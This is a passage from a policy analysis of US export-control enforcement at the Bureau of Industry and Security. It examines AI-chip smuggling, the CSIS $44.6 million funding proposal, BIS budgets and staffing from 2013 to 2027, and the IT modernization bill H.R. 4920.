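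Both parts give BIS more to check. An officer can count the servers in a data center but cannot tell from the count who is using them from another country, so the rule makes data centers investigate who owns and controls their customers. Of the five named countries, only Singapore had a resident export control officer in mid-2025. BIS has since added staff abroad, and these countries are an obvious place to send them.

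The rule came out during a scandal involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (CBS News, 2026) linked the two, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the affair. Huang was no longer chief executive at the time, but Nvidia reinstated him later that month. That same week, the company reportedly stopped shipping AI chips to Southeast Asia (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*).

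On 1 December a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia in several smuggling investigations. AsiaOne, which carried the story as *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), reported that prosecutors were treating the company as a witness, not as the focus of the investigations.

### How much gets through

Enforcement statistics are not enough to estimate how much smuggling BIS misses. BIS reported more than 2,600 seizures in fiscal year 2024 and only 232 in 2025, while detentions of shipments stayed at just over 700. Smuggling may have fallen, inspectors may have missed more of it, or BIS may have changed how it counts seizures. Fines are no better as a measure, because they often come years after the sale and depend heavily on a few large companies. A reliable estimate would require evidence that does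 not depend on BIS catching the smuggling, such as an audit of randomly chosen shipments or a count of the chips in use in China.

The Super Micro case gives a sense of scale. C4ADS found Chinese institutions paying about $30,000 per restricted chip. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the alleged scheme would buy about 83,000 chips. The servers probably held fewer, because part of a server's price covers other components. The alleged scheme was worth more than 1,000 times the $1.7 million in purchases that C4ADS found, so public contracts may show only a tiny part of the trade.

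People inside a company may know about a scheme that neither software nor a site visit would expose. At Cadence, for example, the legal team had worked out who the customer was. The agency's appropriation already allows it to pay informers, so rewards for tips would not require a new kind of spending.

### Helping exporters comply

Some violations begin with a misunderstanding of the rules, and hiring more agents is an expensive way to prevent those. BIS said Applied Materials had used the wrong legal test, and that Bosch's small compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with a new rule in 2020. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) warned that government training and outreach for exporters had slowed while penalties rose, and that pending bills could raise fines further. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (November 2026), also published by CSIS, made a similar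 complaint and proposed steps to keep the burden on companies manageable.

BIS can point out that its exporter services office answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before. That could mean better service, or that companies had more questions because they were getting less guidance elsewhere.

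## Paying for it: the $44.6 million request and what Congress did

The $44.6 million a year that CSIS wanted for BIS had three parts. The largest was $25 million a year for five years to buy data, combine it on a modern platform, hire analysts who could use the platform, and train staff. Another $18.4 million would pay for 48 enforcement positions, and $1.2 million for secure rooms where those employees could handle classified material. Funding all three parts for five years would cost $223 million, but CSIS set an end date only for the $25 million part.

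### Where the figures came from

The CSIS report bases its $25 million estimate on what people who build comparable systems for intelligence and other federal agencies said one would cost, and on consultations with officials and technology companies. It does not itemize the estimate, so readers cannot tell how much would go to setting up the system and how much to data subscriptions, which BIS would have to keep paying for.

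The CSIS report is also inconsistent about what the $25 million covers. In one passage, the money would build, maintain and staff the system, and training is among its listed uses. In another, the report requests $25 million a year "in addition to the initial system buildout, updates, training, and maintenance". If the second passage is correct, the total cost is higher by an unknown amount.

The report gives no calculation for the figure of 48 positions either. The number is oddly precise for one drawn from interviews, which suggests that it came from an existing budget proposal, but CSIS named no source. Each position would cost about $383,000 a year, which is far more than a salary and presumably includes benefits, travel, vehicles and equipment.

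### The promised return

CSIS wrote that the extra money was likely to be among the best investments "available anywhere in U.S. national security", basing this on a comparison with military aid to Ukraine. The United States had given Ukraine $18.3 billion in weapons and security assistance since the 2022 invasion, partly to destroy Russian weapons that contained American parts. CSIS asked how many of those Russian weapons would never have reached the battlefield if BIS had received a tiny fraction of that sum between 2014 and 2022.

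The request equals about 0.24 percent of the aid, so better enforcement would have paid for itself if it had cut the cost of arming Ukraine by that percentage. Even a one-in-ten chance of a 2.4 percent cut would have been enough. This low threshold is a good reason to take the request seriously.

But CSIS did not estimate how many weapons enforcement would prevent, and the number could be small, since most types of foreign components that RUSI found in Russian weapons were not under U.S. export controls. CSIS also compared the investment only with the aid to Ukraine. Ranking it among the best anywhere would require comparing it with other ways of spending $44.6 million, such as hiring customs inspectors or helping allied governments enforce their own controls.

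### How much the budget had grown

The Biden administration had already asked Congress to raise the agency's budget by $66 million in fiscal year 2023. CSIS argued that very little of this would help with export controls:

| Part of the requested increase | Amount |
|---|---|
| New program to police imports of foreign communications technology | $36 million |
| Making up for inflation since fiscal year 2020 | $23 million |
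| Remainder | $7 million |
| Total | $66 million |

The first deduction is simple, because checking imported Huawei equipment does not help stop chips from leaving the country. The second depends on which earlier budget is used for comparison. BIS would have had about $30 million more for its older work than before the increase, but CSIS estimated that this would have bought only $7 million more than the 2020 budget did. The administration had also prepared the request before the invasion of Ukraine and the October 7 controls, so it did not account for the work they created.

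CSIS also made the broader claim that the agency's funding, adjusted for inflation, had been flat for more than a decade. Figures GAO published in 2025 seem to contradict this. They show that funding rose from about $94 million in 2013 to $191 million in 2024, an increase of 52 percent after inflation.

Much of the disagreement comes from the years compared. GAO's series starts at a low point, because Congress took back $8.2 million of the agency's 2013 money. It ends two years after CSIS wrote, and $58 million of the $97 million increase came in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The series also includes the new imports office, which received $26 million of the 2023 increase. Excluding that $26 million lowers real growth from 2013 to 2024 from 52 percent to about 32 percent, and also adding the $8.2 million back to 2013 lowers it to about 21 percent.

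The latest budget CSIS could examine was the one for 2022. The regular appropriation that year was $141 million, 38 percent more than the 2013 budget before the cut. Consumer prices had risen by about 24 percent, so the budget grew by about 11 percent in real terms over nine years, and Congress intended part of the 2022 money for the imports program. Calling the budget "flat" was therefore a fairly small exaggeration.

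BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but 104 of the 182 new positions went to the imports office. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. The branch that processes licenses and writes the rules grew from 217 to 218, although BIS processed 53 percent more license applications in 2023 than in 2013. CSIS expected better software to speed up licensing, but it did not ask for more licensing officers.

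### The money year by year

Congress had begun to add money before CSIS published its report. In March 2022, its supplemental appropriation for Ukraine included $22.1 million that BIS could spend until September 2024. CSIS's claim that the budget had shrunk in real terms since 2020 is true only if this money is excluded.

The supplement could arguably be left out, because the money was temporary and Congress barred BIS from using it to add permanent positions. BIS created 57 temporary jobs instead. Over the next two years, it moved 56 of those employees into vacant permanent positions, 26 in enforcement and 30 in licensing and related work, and paid them from its regular budget. The supplement therefore filled existing vacancies but did not permanently enlarge the agency.

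| Fiscal year | Funding for BIS | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $133 million | |
| 2022 | $141 million, plus the $22.1 million supplement | First money for the imports program |
| 2023 | $191 million | Increase of $50 million, including $26 million for the imports office |
| 2024 | $191 million | None |
| 2025 | $191 million | Administration withheld $20 million |
| 2026 | $235 million | Increase of $44 million |
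| 2027 | $450 million requested | Proposed increase of $215 million |

Congress passed the 2023 increase in late December 2022, a few weeks after the CSIS report came out, so the report probably had little influence on the amount. After the imports office received its share, about $24 million remained for everything else, almost exactly what CSIS had set aside for inflation. By the report's method, the increase did little more than restore the purchasing power that export control work had lost since 2020.

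The budget then stayed at $191 million for two more years. For fiscal year 2025, Congress passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that kept BIS at the 2024 level. In March 2025 the administration withheld $20 million of that money, nearly half the amount CSIS had wanted to add.

BIS had probably still not received the $20 million by July. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) put the House's proposed increase for 2026 at $112 million above the enacted budget, or $132 million by another count. The second figure implies that BIS had only $171 million to spend in 2025.

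For 2026, the House bill included $303 million, the full amount the administration had requested, according to Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce-Justice-Science bill* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee approved $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final amount was $235 million, much closer to the Senate committee's figure.

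The resulting increase of $44 million almost matches the $44.6 million that CSIS had requested three years earlier, but the match is partly a coincidence. At 2.5 percent annual inflation, BIS would have needed about $15 million of the increase just to keep up with prices since 2023. The agency also used the money differently than CSIS had proposed. Enforcement gained 52 positions between 2024 and July 2026, slightly more than the 48 in the report, but there is no public sign of a comparable investment in data and software.

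### The $450 million request for 2027

In April 2026 the administration asked for far more than CSIS had proposed. It requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, which would nearly double the agency's budget. The request included 370 more enforcement positions, almost eight times the CSIS figure, at an average cost of about $484,000 each, compared with $383,000 in the CSIS proposal. Inflation explains part of the difference in cost, and a different mix of staff may explain more, since officers posted abroad are likely to cost more than analysts in Washington.

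At that price the 370 positions would cost about $179 million a year, or more than four-fifths of the proposed increase. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* described the request as focused almost entirely on enforcement, with little for licensing support. The CSIS proposal had the same gap, and exporters were complaining about slow licensing at the time. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned of "historic backlogs" at BIS in a statement from the committee's Democrats that month.

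BIS has not shown how it calculates its staffing needs, so it is hard to judge whether it needs 370 more enforcement staff. GAO found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. Its last agency-wide plan dated from 2016, and BIS did not mention it in budget requests after fiscal year 2017. Officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead, and that legal limits on spending often forced them to cut their requests substantially.

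BIS gave GAO a document from March 2024 that argued for more enforcement and technical experts. The agency said it had used a staffing model to produce the numbers, but it did not include the model. GAO objected that the agency's workload statistics counted tasks, such as end-use checks, but did not record how long each one took, which is needed to work out how many people the tasks require. The Commerce Department agreed to develop a long-term plan.

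New positions also take time to fill. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 19 of the 247 enforcement positions were vacant. Adding 370 more would more than double the 299 positions enforcement had in July 2026, and new investigators need training before they can handle complex cases.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The $252.5 million penalty against Applied Materials would cover 370 positions for more than a year. But without the Cadence settlement, the agency's administrative penalties for 2025 would have covered only a small part of a year of those positions, so the promise depends on finding one or two very large offenders every year.

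Fines are also a poor measure of an agent's value. An agent who stops a shipment of AI chips before it leaves port may bring in no money, and one who deters companies from breaking the rules will reduce the fines BIS collects.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, urged the leaders of both appropriations committees to fund the whole requested increase. In May the House committee approved a spending bill by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill contained the full $450 million, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats. The narrow vote is weak evidence of how much support BIS has, because the same bill funds the Justice Department, NASA and many other agencies.

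Committee approval alone provides no money. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, from the budget tracker fedbudgetguy, listed no Senate action as of late May. In July the House Rules Committee prepared a floor vote on a continuing resolution for fiscal year 2027, which suggests that House leaders did not expect to finish the regular spending bills before the year began on 1 October. A continuing resolution would normally keep BIS near its 2026 level of $235 million, which is too little to start hiring hundreds of people.

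### A bill to replace the agency's computer systems

Congress usually authorizes programs and funds them in separate laws. An authorization permits a program and can cap its cost, while an appropriation lets the agency spend. The bill closest to the CSIS technology proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2025), would authorize $25 million a year. That is the same annual amount CSIS recommended, but for four years instead of five. Even if the bill became law, BIS could not spend the money until Congress appropriated it.

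Jason Crow, a Democrat from Colorado, sponsors the act. In June 2024 he proposed adding nearly the same text to the annual defense bill (Crow 2024, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36*). That August he introduced it as a separate bill with a Republican and a Democratic cosponsor (U.S. House of Representatives 2024). It did not become law before that Congress ended, and he reintroduced it in August 2025 as H.R. 4920.

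Like the CSIS report, Crow's bill aims to give BIS new systems for identifying shell companies and evasive trade patterns, and for exchanging data more easily with other agencies. But the bill covers more of the agency's ordinary office work, including case management, cybersecurity and the systems exporters use to deal with BIS. Artificial intelligence, central to the CSIS proposal, appears only in a non-binding passage about what the new systems should be able to incorporate over time.

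The bill would also leave BIS considerable freedom. It says the head of BIS "shall" modernize the systems if Congress provides the money, but only that he "should" adopt the particular features. It advises BIS to reassess its staffing during the project and consult Congress on whether it needs more people or fewer, but does not authorize any enforcement positions.

The two figures of $25 million a year may match because Crow's staff had read the CSIS report, or because they and CSIS had consulted the same experts. Neither version of the bill mentions CSIS, nor does the committee Democrats' announcement, so there is no direct evidence that the report influenced the bill.

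The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 4920 by 39 votes to 5 on 22 April 2026, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The same day, it approved another bill to station more export control officers abroad. Meeks welcomed both but complained that the committee had acted on some technically complex measures without first hearing public testimony from BIS.

A week later the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, calculated that H.R. 4920 would lead to $99 million in spending by 2031. CBO's *H.R. 4920* (2026) takes the figure of $25 million a year from the bill and estimates only how quickly BIS would spend it, so it does not confirm that $25 million is the right amount.

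Crow tried the defense bill again in June, with different wording on money. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Crow, 2026) proposed taking the $25 million a year from "the funds appropriated for the Bureau of Industry and Security". At the 2026 budget level, BIS would have had to set aside about 11 percent of its money for new systems and cut other spending. CSIS had wanted the technology money added to the agency's budget.

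The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may debate. Its largely alphabetical list for the defense bill has no entry for Crow between Crawford and Davidson. The House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). House and Senate negotiators could still add Crow's text to the final version.
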